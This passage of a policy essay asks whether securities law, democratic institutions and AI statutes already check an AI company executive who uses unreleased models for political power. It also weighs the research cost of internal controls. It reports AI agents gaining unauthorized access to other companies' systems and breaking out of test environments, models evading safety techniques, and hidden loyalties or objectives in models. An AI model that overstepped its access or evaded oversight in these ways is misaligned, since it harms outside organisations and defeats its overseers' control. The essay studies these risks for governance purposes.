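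Even where the rules apply, they apply unevenly. Alphabet earns more than $100 billion a year, so a sum that would stand out in a small company's accounts is too small to notice in Alphabet's. A newly listed company does not have to report on its financial controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic probably means early 2028.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is a good test of how much securities rules make companies disclose, because the company was unusually willing to discuss its own dangers. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing, while Meta's ran to 15,600, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

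Some of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 concern the company's internal use of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the models do a growing share of the company's coding and research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine that work, or introduce weaknesses into the company's systems and the training of later models. Anthropic also says that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques and may work too fast for human reviewers to follow. It discloses that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It also says that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

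All of these passages are about what models might do without being told to, or what AI might do to the world in general. None of the warnings that Mills and Nolan picked out concerns an executive who uses an obedient model for a private goal. The prospectus discloses the founders' voting control, which shows investors who can win a shareholder vote but not who may open a private session with an unreleased model. Kevin Frazier, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board even on the release of a dangerous model.

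The SEC does not vouch for the prospectus, whose cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A company with weak safeguards can satisfy the disclosure rules by describing them accurately.

### The campaign request under these rules

If the chief executive of a listed developer goes ahead with the unlogged campaign request, the company's disclosure duties depend partly on whose campaign it is.

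If a chief executive who is running for office uses the company's servers for the campaign, that use seems to count as a perk, as private flights on the company jet do. Each year a listed company must describe the personal benefits it gives a top executive if they total $10,000 or more. The SEC enforces this rule. In 2018 Dow Chemical paid $1.75 million after leaving out about $3 million of benefits to its chief executive. But the rules value a perk at the extra cost to the company, which could be little more than the cost of electricity if the company has already leased the servers. The disclosure might also appear months after the election.

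Securities law can expose misuse more quickly if the company's code of ethics already prohibits it. A listed company must disclose within four business days when its board exempts the chief executive from the code. If the code prohibited anyone from using unreleased models for private ends or without a log, the company would have to disclose an exception for the chief executive by that deadline. Without such a rule, there would be no exemption to disclose, so securities law can make an internal control more effective but cannot replace it.

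Securities regulation exposes even less if the campaign is meant to elect legislators who favour light regulation of AI. No SEC rule requires companies to disclose political spending as such, and since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used the agency's budget to stop it from finishing one. The remaining trigger for disclosure is size, and accountants' usual starting point is 5% of profit. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which makes a profit of about $1.8 billion and a threshold of roughly $92 million. A project that used $30 million of computing power in a quarter would fall well below that.

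The request in the example is for a large share of the company's computing power, enough to affect its accounts. Costs would rise or service to customers would suffer, and the company would have to explain a material change in its results. It might say only that spending on research had increased. If the spending was not on research, that statement would be false. A listed company must also keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, whatever the amount.

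Congress imposed this bookkeeping duty in 1977, after the Watergate investigations led the SEC to secret corporate funds for politicians at home and abroad. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments. This is the critics' best precedent, since securities regulators uncovered hidden political activity by executives. But they did so by tracing payments, and a chief executive who asks a model for a campaign plan leaves no payment to trace. No SEC form requires companies to report what executives type into the company's models.

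Auditors test safeguards against unauthorized use of the company's assets, but only where that use could have a material effect on the financial statements. The related duty to keep internal accounting controls allows access to assets with management's authorization, and management includes the chief executive. In 2024, a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's claim that this duty also covered cybersecurity at SolarWinds, because the statute concerns financial accounting. The duty probably wouldn't cover a log of model use either.

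The judge did allow a different claim to proceed, that SolarWinds had misled investors with a flattering description of its security practices, but the SEC dropped the case in 2025. A developer that tells the public it logs and reviews all internal use, but exempts its chief executive, might face a similar claim, though it can avoid that risk by making no such statement.

If the engineer who sets up the access sees the company record the project in its accounts as research, that is a plausible securities violation, and a tip to the SEC could bring protection and even an award. If the engineer knows only that the boss wants private sessions and seems to be planning something alarming, there may be no violation to report. California's newer AI statute protects some reports about catastrophic risks, but the SEC programme was not designed for such reports.

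### Rules for the benefit of investors

Proponents of internal controls can reply, more basically, that securities law protects investors from deception. A power grab may break none of its rules if it enriches shareholders and nobody lies to them about it. A plan to capture a government would be important to investors, and therefore legally material. But a company that says nothing about it has misled nobody, and shareholders whose stock has gone up have no loss to sue over.

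Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a related complaint that the prospectus covers many kinds of harm, but as costs that might fall on Anthropic. The article proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" in which the company would report, among other things, which people check its AI and whether they have the authority, time and records to overrule it. Chakravorti is concerned with deskilled workers and faulty fraud algorithms rather than coups, but a reviewer of executives' model use would need the same authority and records, so the statement would mean little at a company that kept no logs.

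This reply has a limit because most secret projects require some lying, and the lies may be illegal even if the project is legal. But an executive who is careful about money and says little in public could still avoid most of those lies.

### Recent moves to loosen the rules

The securities regulation that critics rely on is also becoming less strict. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up share offerings by companies that require investors to arbitrate their claims privately. It reasoned that the securities statutes do not override the federal law that favours arbitration. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, objects that this lets insiders avoid scrutiny and accountability. Arbitration is usually confidential, so less evidence would reach the public. A 2025 amendment to Delaware law seems to bar such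 clauses for companies incorporated there, including Anthropic. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where, as Renta notes, companies can now also block shareholders without very large holdings from suing insiders.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report results twice a year instead of every quarter, arguing that they should be able to choose the schedule that suits them and save on compliance. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that investment advisers' groups expect wider gaps in information and higher costs for clients. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed; the chairman thought the letters misunderstood the proposal. The number of comments is weak evidence because campaigns can generate letters.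 Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) offers stronger criticism from four accounting scholars, who conclude that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. In the case of the campaign request, the change could keep an odd jump in computing costs out of the published accounts for months longer.

Another proposal from that month would reduce what most listed companies disclose, to encourage more companies to go public and stay public. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supports simpler categories but told the SEC that this version goes too far. Under the proposal, about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed could omit risk factors from their periodic reports and would not need an outside auditor's opinion on their controls. The relief depends largely on company size, so the average company receiving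 it would be very different from a frontier developer.

Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed requiring fewer senior officers to detail their pay and letting companies declare fewer perks, again to make compliance easier. This latest proposal bears more directly on chief executives, because perk disclosure is one of the few rules that might catch their private use of a model.

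### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and achieved

Sarbanes-Oxley is useful evidence about proportionality whether or not securities law would expose the campaign request, because Congress has already had a version of this argument. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships run by its finance chief. The board had set aside the company's code of conduct to let him run them. Six months later, a small team of internal auditors at WorldCom, a telephone company, found that the company had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments.

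Fraud was already illegal, directors already owed fiduciary duties, and both companies had outside auditors. Congress decided this was not enough and required controls inside companies, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. This is a fairly direct precedent against the claim that a prohibition makes internal controls unnecessary. The precedent is weaker in one respect, because Congress acted after investors had lost tens of billions of dollars, and proponents of AI controls have no comparable disaster to point to.

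Section 404 cost companies much more than the SEC had expected. In 2003 the agency estimated that it would cost the average company $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the total first-year cost at more than $4 million for the mostly large companies that replied. Auditors had been testing nearly everything, so in 2007 regulators told them to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. An SEC study two years later found that the average cost had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

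Small companies suffered most, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. In a 2010 study, the finance scholar Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. He found that the rule made reported earnings more cautious but on balance reduced the market value of small firms. That year Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from having an outside auditor give an opinion on their controls, though their managers still have to assess those controls.

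The exemption also had drawbacks. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2013 that exempt companies had to correct their accounts more often than other companies. Companies that choose to stay small may differ in other ways, so neither comparison is conclusive. In a 2014 review of a decade of research, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan thought the law's costs had fallen and its benefits were probably real, but could not say whether it had been worth it, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

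Critics can say that a regulator misjudged the cost of internal controls by a wide margin, and that researchers still cannot show a clear net benefit from a law about money, which is far easier to measure than the risk of a power grab. Proponents can reply that the outside audit was the expensive part, that better targeting made it cheaper, and that frontier developers are among the large companies for which fixed costs matter least. Many of the controls are also familiar, because companies already have to restrict who can change their financial software, keep records of the changes and stop one person from both making and approving a payment in order to satisfy section 404.

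Those controls work less well against the people at the top. A study for the accounting bodies that publish the standard framework for internal controls looked at fraud cases the SEC brought between 1998 and 2007, both before and after the new law. In 89% of them, the agency named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both. Senior executives can tell subordinates to make an exception, which auditors call "management override". A version of section 404 for AI models would have the same weakness if the chief executive could authorize an unlogged session.

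## Whether democratic institutions already stand in the way

A chief executive who gets past the board and the auditors would still face institutions outside the company when trying to take over a country. Prosecutors can bring charges, judges can block illegal acts, and legislators can hold hearings or change the law. Reporters would be eager to cover the attempt, and voters can remove any politician who helps. The armed forces don't take orders from the chief executive, and rival companies would have strong reasons to resist. A critic could fairly say that rich democracies have survived for generations on these defences, without logging what chief executives ask AI models to do.

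Few critics have argued at length that democratic institutions already stand in the way of such power grabs, but proponents of internal controls concede much of the argument. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that power will stay distributed by default as one of the main arguments against working on the problem, and accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

### How rare coups are

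The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled the most widely used list of coups. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), they counted 457 attempts and classed 227 as successful because the plotters held power for at least seven days. More than two thirds of the attempts were in Africa and Latin America, and about a dozen were in Europe.

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi compared democracies by income in *Modernization* (1997), using data from 1950 to 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years with annual income above $6,055 per person (in 1985 dollars, a little under $20,000 today), and none collapsed. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 collapsed. Thailand is the closest thing to an exception since then, as generals took power there in 2006 and 2014 when income was near that threshold.

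The risk of collapse could be above zero even though there were no collapses in 736 years. If a rich democracy had a chance *p* of collapsing in any one year, the chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 736, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. A yearly risk much above 1 in 250 is therefore hard to reconcile with the record, but the record is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 300 from one of 1 in 30,000. The difference matters because a risk of 1 in 250 a year adds up to about 8% over two decades.

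Powell and Thyne count only illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting government. That excludes elected leaders who pack the courts and rewrite the rules until nobody can remove them, and richer countries have a less reassuring record against such leaders. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates democracies, judged in 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes mature democracies as robust against their armies but less so against their own leaders. An AI company's chief executive might offer such a leader an exceptional model rather than act alone.

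There are hardly any recorded cases of companies trying to seize power themselves, which is why Davidson calls the idea speculative. The best-known precedents involve American fruit companies in poor countries. The banana trader Samuel Zemurray, for example, financed an armed revolt in Honduras around 1911 to bring back a friendly president. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has turned its weapons on its own government, and offers two explanations. Using the weapons requires soldiers, who are trained by the armed forces and committed to the law, and several rival suppliers would have to conspire.

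The base rate is therefore good evidence that nobody will seize a rich democracy with a few battalions, but much weaker evidence that a company couldn't do so with a technology no earlier plotter had.

### Why the checks hold

Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) to explain how coups succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they try to seize the radio station. A small part of the army can be enough if the rest believes the coup has succeeded. By the same logic, a coup fails when enough people refuse to cooperate and can see one another refusing.

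In December 2024, democratic institutions in South Korea, a rich democracy, stopped a president's attempt to impose martial law. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it at about 10:30 p.m. and sent troops to parliament. Crowds gathered outside and people streamed the scene live. Some legislators climbed the fence, and about two and a half hours after the declaration all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to overturn it. One commander later testified to receiving an order to drag legislators out and not passing it on. Yoon gave in before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

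Yoon needed soldiers and officials to obey, and some refused. Everybody could see what was happening, because a president can hardly impose martial law in secret. Parliament was able to act within a few hours. Most of the checks on the critic's list, whether used by judges, journalists or voters, also depend on cooperation, visibility and time to respond.

The chief executive's campaign request differs from this at every point. It needs the cooperation of perhaps one engineer and happens on a private computer system, with no public event from which anyone could learn that it is time to respond.

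Election law covers some of the ways executives could use an AI company to gain power. Federal law forbids companies to give candidates for federal office anything of value, so an executive who used the company's servers to run for Congress would be taking an illegal contribution. But since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), companies may spend unlimited amounts on their own campaigning, provided they do not coordinate it with a candidate. They have to report spending that urges people to vote for or against someone, but they do not have to report that their executives asked a model which legislators are vulnerable. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces these rules, needs four commissioners to open an investigation and fell below that number in May 2025.

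Criminal penalties are harsher at later stages of a power grab. Seditious conspiracy, an agreement to overthrow the government or resist its authority by force, carries up to 20 years in prison. Stewart Rhodes, who led the Oath Keepers militia, was sentenced to 18 years for it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and was freed in January 2025 when President Trump commuted the sentence. As his case shows, the penalty for a political crime depends partly on who holds office later. The offence also requires force, which a campaign plan does not involve.

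### What AI would change

Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, gave a general version of the proponents' reply in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Qureshi. Hadshar said that checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels", and doubts that they will simply carry over to AI that works much faster. Laws and elections might remain formally in place while a small group uses a huge AI workforce to get around them.

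This reply combines claims of very different strength, and a critic is entitled to ask which of them are already true.

The loss of visibility has already happened with today's AI. A legislator who would object to the campaign request has no way to find out about it.

AI already reduces the time available to respond in some areas. In cyber operations, models can do harm before people notice, and by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Models can also already persuade voters, which bears directly on the campaign request. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four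 times the effect earlier studies found for political advertisements. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a real campaign would struggle to get opposing voters to do that.

AI's skill at long-range political strategy is less certain. In 2025, Davidson expected it to come later than skill in coding and mathematics, because models learn fastest when they get quick automatic feedback. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are consistent with this but do little to settle it, because a computer can check a proof, while the only real test of a plan to outmanoeuvre a legislature is to try it.

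The claim that AI will remove the need for human cooperation rests mostly on forecasts. AI now does much of the coding at the companies that build it, but soldiers, police officers, judges and officials are still people. Governments would have to build an automated army before a company could command one. The company would then have to put a secret loyalty into the software, which might be hard for reasons discussed in AXRP's interview. Someone could find the loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. An automated force would probably contain hundreds of different systems, and the company would have to keep control of all or most of the important ones while military reviewers looked for foreign sabotage. However, Davidson applies Singh's reasoning to machines and thinks that control of a tenth of the force might be enough if the rest were built to do nothing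 in a constitutional crisis.

Hadshar acknowledges this dependence on forecasts. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI had stopped improving at its December 2025 level, extreme concentration of power would not be a great worry, and companies' influence would stay within its historical range. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still lack the ability that matters most here, which is to let a government function, or suppress a protest, without large numbers of willing people.

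Hadshar's main worry does not involve a coup, so a dataset of coups would not record it, which is another reason to be careful with base rates. In one scenario, Americans still vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Most people no longer have jobs, and they support whoever promises the most generous handouts, while a few owners decide foreign policy and investment. Qureshi found it hard to believe that people would give up political rights they had fought for over decades. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote but argued that it would come to matter less.

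AI might also strengthen the checks. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make government more transparent and make it easier to learn what large numbers of people want. It also points out that most powerful people today stand to lose if a rival takes everything. Journalists with good AI could search political spending records far more thoroughly than they do now, but an AI session that isn't logged would leave them no records to search.

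The critic has a strong case about the last stages of a power grab, where thousands of people would have to go along with something openly illegal. But democratic institutions are poorly placed to notice the early stages, when the executive is only gathering advice and advantages, even if AI never improves again. Internal controls deal mainly with those early stages, so they overlap with democratic institutions less than the objection assumes.

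### What AI law requires inside companies

Legislators could close this gap by making companies report on internal use, and some have started to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 took effect that month, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws have nearly identical provisions on internal use.

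Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also normally send the state a confidential summary every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

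Kwon and Casper find three weaknesses in these rules. Neither statute defines "extensively", so it is unclear when the duty to review begins. The company decides when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, although a model in internal use may change a little every day. The states receive summaries instead of the underlying data and have no independent way to check them. Unlike California, New York requires developers to register, so its officials know which companies to ask.

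For the campaign request, the definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle than any of these. California's statute covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A model that obeys a chief executive's instructions meets none of these conditions. Even a successful takeover of the government might not count if nobody was hurt.

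The statute's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. The statute requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who sets up the executive's private access may not be one of them. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

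California can, however, fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework. If a company's framework promised to log all internal use, including executives' use, the state could enforce that promise. But the company would have to adopt the control first, as with listed companies' ethics codes.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It applies to AI that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal use of a frontier model in the EU would count, because companies connect their models to tools and other systems. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, but in their view a company that uses AI to develop commercial models does not qualify. Companies can show that they comply by signing the accompanying code of practice, which requires them to manage serious risks throughout a model's life.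 The code lists harmful manipulation among those risks and defines it to include targeting large populations or important decision-makers in ways that could undermine democracy, which is the closest any rule in this area comes to the campaign request.

European rules require a company to report in detail on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, European officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. They can ask for more, but only if they know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper's clearest example of this problem is a proposed American law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the federal government demand a developer's code, training data and model, but officials would first have to know which companies had something worth demanding, and they have no sign that a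 purely internal model exists. At nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site.

Stix and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in April 2025. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that a court could read "deploy" in most of them to include use within the company. SB 53 and RAISE, which came later, define the word as making a model available to a third party, so internal use falls under separate, lighter duties. Legislators could change this by adding misuse by insiders to the risks that developers must assess. The amendment would be modest, but a company could hardly assess that risk in good faith without tracking what its insiders did.

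### What governments did in 2026

In 2026, American and European institutions responded to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Their response is the best available evidence of how fast these institutions can act and how far they can intervene inside an AI company.

The White House made the first public move on September 29, when President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, describes four layers of control: an outside auditor, an independent board committee, technical controls on the models, and an internal team to make sure everything works.

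Trump called the accord "morally binding", but, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out, it sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", whereas the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning their own standards body but could not agree on whether it should test models itself or leave that to others, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

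The accord could help guard against power grabs even though it lacks penalties. Directors could learn about a chief executive's private sessions through a board committee that hears directly from outside auditors and an internal control team. The controls reported to that committee currently look for models that hack or that help with biological and chemical weapons. The published description does not say that the committee should look at who is giving the models their instructions.

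Other authorities began to use their legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation in the summer and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that a break-in by the company's agents in July was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

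This gives some support to critics of these controls, because it is evidence against the claim that governments cannot act on what happens inside an AI company. Within about five months, three public authorities were pursuing two of the most valuable companies in the world over things that happened during internal testing. The FTC did so under an existing general consumer law. Executives may have to answer questions under oath.

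But all of these cases concern unsafe conduct by AI, not a person using AI to gain power. The authorities found out about them because the agents broke into other organizations' systems, which left victims outside the company, and because the companies disclosed what had happened. A chief executive who uses an obedient model in a private session leaves no such victim, and is the only person who knows everything and doesn't want to disclose it.

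The timing is also less comforting. California sued four months after the July break-in, and by early December no court or regulator had imposed a penalty. That is quick for the law, and adequate if the aim is to make companies safer next year, but an election campaign can be over in that time. South Korea's legislators needed only a few hours to act, but they knew within minutes what they were dealing with.

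### Competition between companies

AI companies themselves tend to cite rival companies as the check on their power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* rejects control of the economy by any "one company or oligopoly".

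The argument is reasonable, and Forethought makes much the same one. If several companies sell models of similar strength, an executive's opponents can get equally good help. A rival candidate can plan an equally clever campaign, a newspaper can investigate, and the government can buy its systems from several suppliers so that no one supplier can disable them all.

Competition does this only for models that people can use. The chief executive in the example wants an unreleased model, while the opposing candidate can buy only what is for sale. Another company may have an equally good unreleased model, but lending it to that candidate would be much the same kind of private intervention in politics. Competition also doesn't let anyone see what happens inside a rival company.

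A large lead would remove the check, and the size of a lead depends on the pace of research as well as the number of months between companies. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and its newest model makes its research ten times faster while its rivals continue at the old pace. In the three months they need to reach its starting point, it makes 30 months of progress at the old pace. These numbers are illustrative, and rivals might speed up soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours says that such a burst of progress might never happen or might peter out, and that cheaper ways to improve models could bring more companies to the frontier. But it also thinks a leader that starts far enough ahead could keep its advantage.

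Altman has discussed this possibility with OpenAI's staff. In October 2026 he described three proposals for how the industry might handle AI far beyond human ability, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm becomes strong enough to "melt" everyone else's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Huxiu reports that he firmly opposed that outcome and preferred an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The third proposal was for the leading laboratories to merge, which would end competition as surely as one firm's victory would. Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for others to agree.

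OpenAI's November statement proposes a way out of this. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI would measure progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If every company kept to the same limit, none could gain an overwhelming lead, and competition would remain a check. The statement does not specify what the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A company determined to break the limit would do so first with an internal model, so inspectors would need access inside the company. Because perplexity measures only how capable a model is, they would still not learn from it what the chief executive was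 using the model for.

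## Whether internal controls would slow research

Competition also gives AI companies a reason to resist internal controls. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, one whose researchers have to wait for approvals may fall behind rivals without such delays. Controls also take up staff time, and AI researchers' time is very expensive. This objection too is partly a reconstruction, though most research managers would recognise it.

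### Where the delay comes from

Prior approval is the most obvious source of delay. A researcher who wants to start a training run has to write a request, and someone else has to read it and perhaps ask questions. That person has other work and goes home in the evening, so a request sent at five o'clock may wait until morning even if it takes two minutes to approve. The researcher can do something else meanwhile, but later has to remember where they left off. Some experiments will never happen because asking is too much bother, and records of waiting times would not include them.

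Restricting access causes a different problem, because it can make some work impossible. A model's weights, for example, are the billions of numbers that training produces. Most staff only need to send the model requests and read its answers, but researchers who study how it works inside have to read and alter the weights. A company can build them an interface that logs what they do, but it will tend to lag behind their newest ideas.

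Safety researchers depend on unrestricted models more than most researchers do. Testers need helpful-only models to measure dangerous capabilities, and researchers who study deception train faulty models on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

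That study involved one model and four teams, but it complicates the case for strict limits. Audits for secret loyalties depend on this kind of research, and under a strict limit on fine-tuning, researchers would need permission to do what the limit is meant to prevent.

Code review would probably add little delay, since engineers already do it. Separation of duties would add a new delay, because an engineer who understands the whole system could no longer fix a fault in a stage that belongs to another team. Audits happen once per model, so the time they take depends on how often a company trains one. A two-week audit of each new model matters little if the company trains one a year, but takes up nearly a quarter of the time if it trains one every two months.

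### What the waiting adds up to

Suppose a company has a thousand researchers who each start two training runs a week, and every run waits four hours for approval. If researchers lose a quarter of that time and use the rest for other work, each loses two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Across the company, this comes to 2,000 hours a week, the work of 50 full-time researchers. Reviewing the 2,000 weekly requests at 15 minutes each would take another 500 hours, the work of 12 or 13 full-time approvers.

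The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the time lost depends on the length of the wait and the share of runs that need approval. Halving the wait would halve the time lost. If only 2% of runs needed approval, the loss would fall to 0.1% of the week, or about two and a half minutes per researcher, and the approvers would have 40 requests to read. Similarly, complying with Sarbanes-Oxley became cheaper once auditors stopped testing nearly everything.

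Some people may lose much more time than the average, though. If the 40 sensitive runs all come from the same 20 people, each of them still loses two hours a week, and they are likely to include the safety researchers who train faulty models on purpose.

The same four-hour wait also causes a larger proportional delay as research speeds up. Researchers work in cycles of having an idea, running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next. When the next step depends on the last result, the wait delays that step by the full four hours, even if the researcher does other useful work in the meantime. Four hours adds 10% to a 40-hour cycle, but 80% if AI shortens the cycle to five hours.

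| Cycle without approval | With a four-hour wait every time | With a four-hour wait in 2% of cycles, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 44 hours (+10%) | 40.08 hours (+0.2%) |
| 20 hours | 24 hours (+20%) | 20.08 hours (+0.4%) |
| 5 hours | 9 hours (+80%) | 5.08 hours (+1.6%) |

A company whose research cycle falls from 40 hours to five works eight times as fast as before. If a four-hour wait is added, the cycle takes nine hours and the company works only 4.4 times as fast. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the wait would limit the company to ten times its old speed.

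Research has already begun to speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, discussed a recent estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

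The pace of progress can double without each research cycle taking half as long, because AI agents also let a company run more experiments in parallel. An agent waiting for one approval can work on something else. The 80% figure therefore applies to a chain of experiments that each depend on the one before, and most research is less sequential than that. Still, requiring a human to approve every run suits slow research better than fast research.

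### What comparable rules have cost

Nobody seems to have tried these controls at a frontier AI company and published how much research time was lost. The closest comparison with measured effects is probably American research on dangerous germs. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, and Congress responded by tightening control over a list of pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that wanted to keep them had to register, limit access to people with a legitimate need, and send those people's names and fingerprints to the government for vetting. The parallel with AI companies extends to the threat from insiders, since the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory and officials designed later versions of the rules with insiders in mind.

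Dias and colleagues (2010) counted the papers published per million dollars of funding for research on two of the listed germs. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, the number fell from 17 before 2002 to 3 afterwards for anthrax, and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a comparison bacterium that the rules did not cover, so the cost per paper was rising anyway, by a factor of about 1.5. Adjusted for that increase, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

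These figures are alarming, but they do not isolate the effect of the rules, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft. Funding for research on the regulated germs rose after 2001, and a field whose funding rises suddenly may not produce as many papers per dollar as before. Morse, who helped to draft the first version of the rules in the 1990s, points out that the study did not account for the kind of research involved. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are costly, and universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants.

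By other measures the field looked healthier. Researchers published more papers on these germs each year than before, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, although many soon left. In interviews, researchers said working together had become slower and more tedious, and nearly all complained about paperwork. About 40% of those who answered a survey in 2004 and 2005 had spent research money on security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these germs. A common complaint was that the same burden applied to germs of very different danger, and the government eventually reserved its strictest requirements for 13 of them.

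The pathogen rules are a better guide to how strict access limits would affect research than to how logging would. A laboratory has to pay for barriers, alarms and sample inventories, but a company that already runs its models on its own servers can record their use cheaply.

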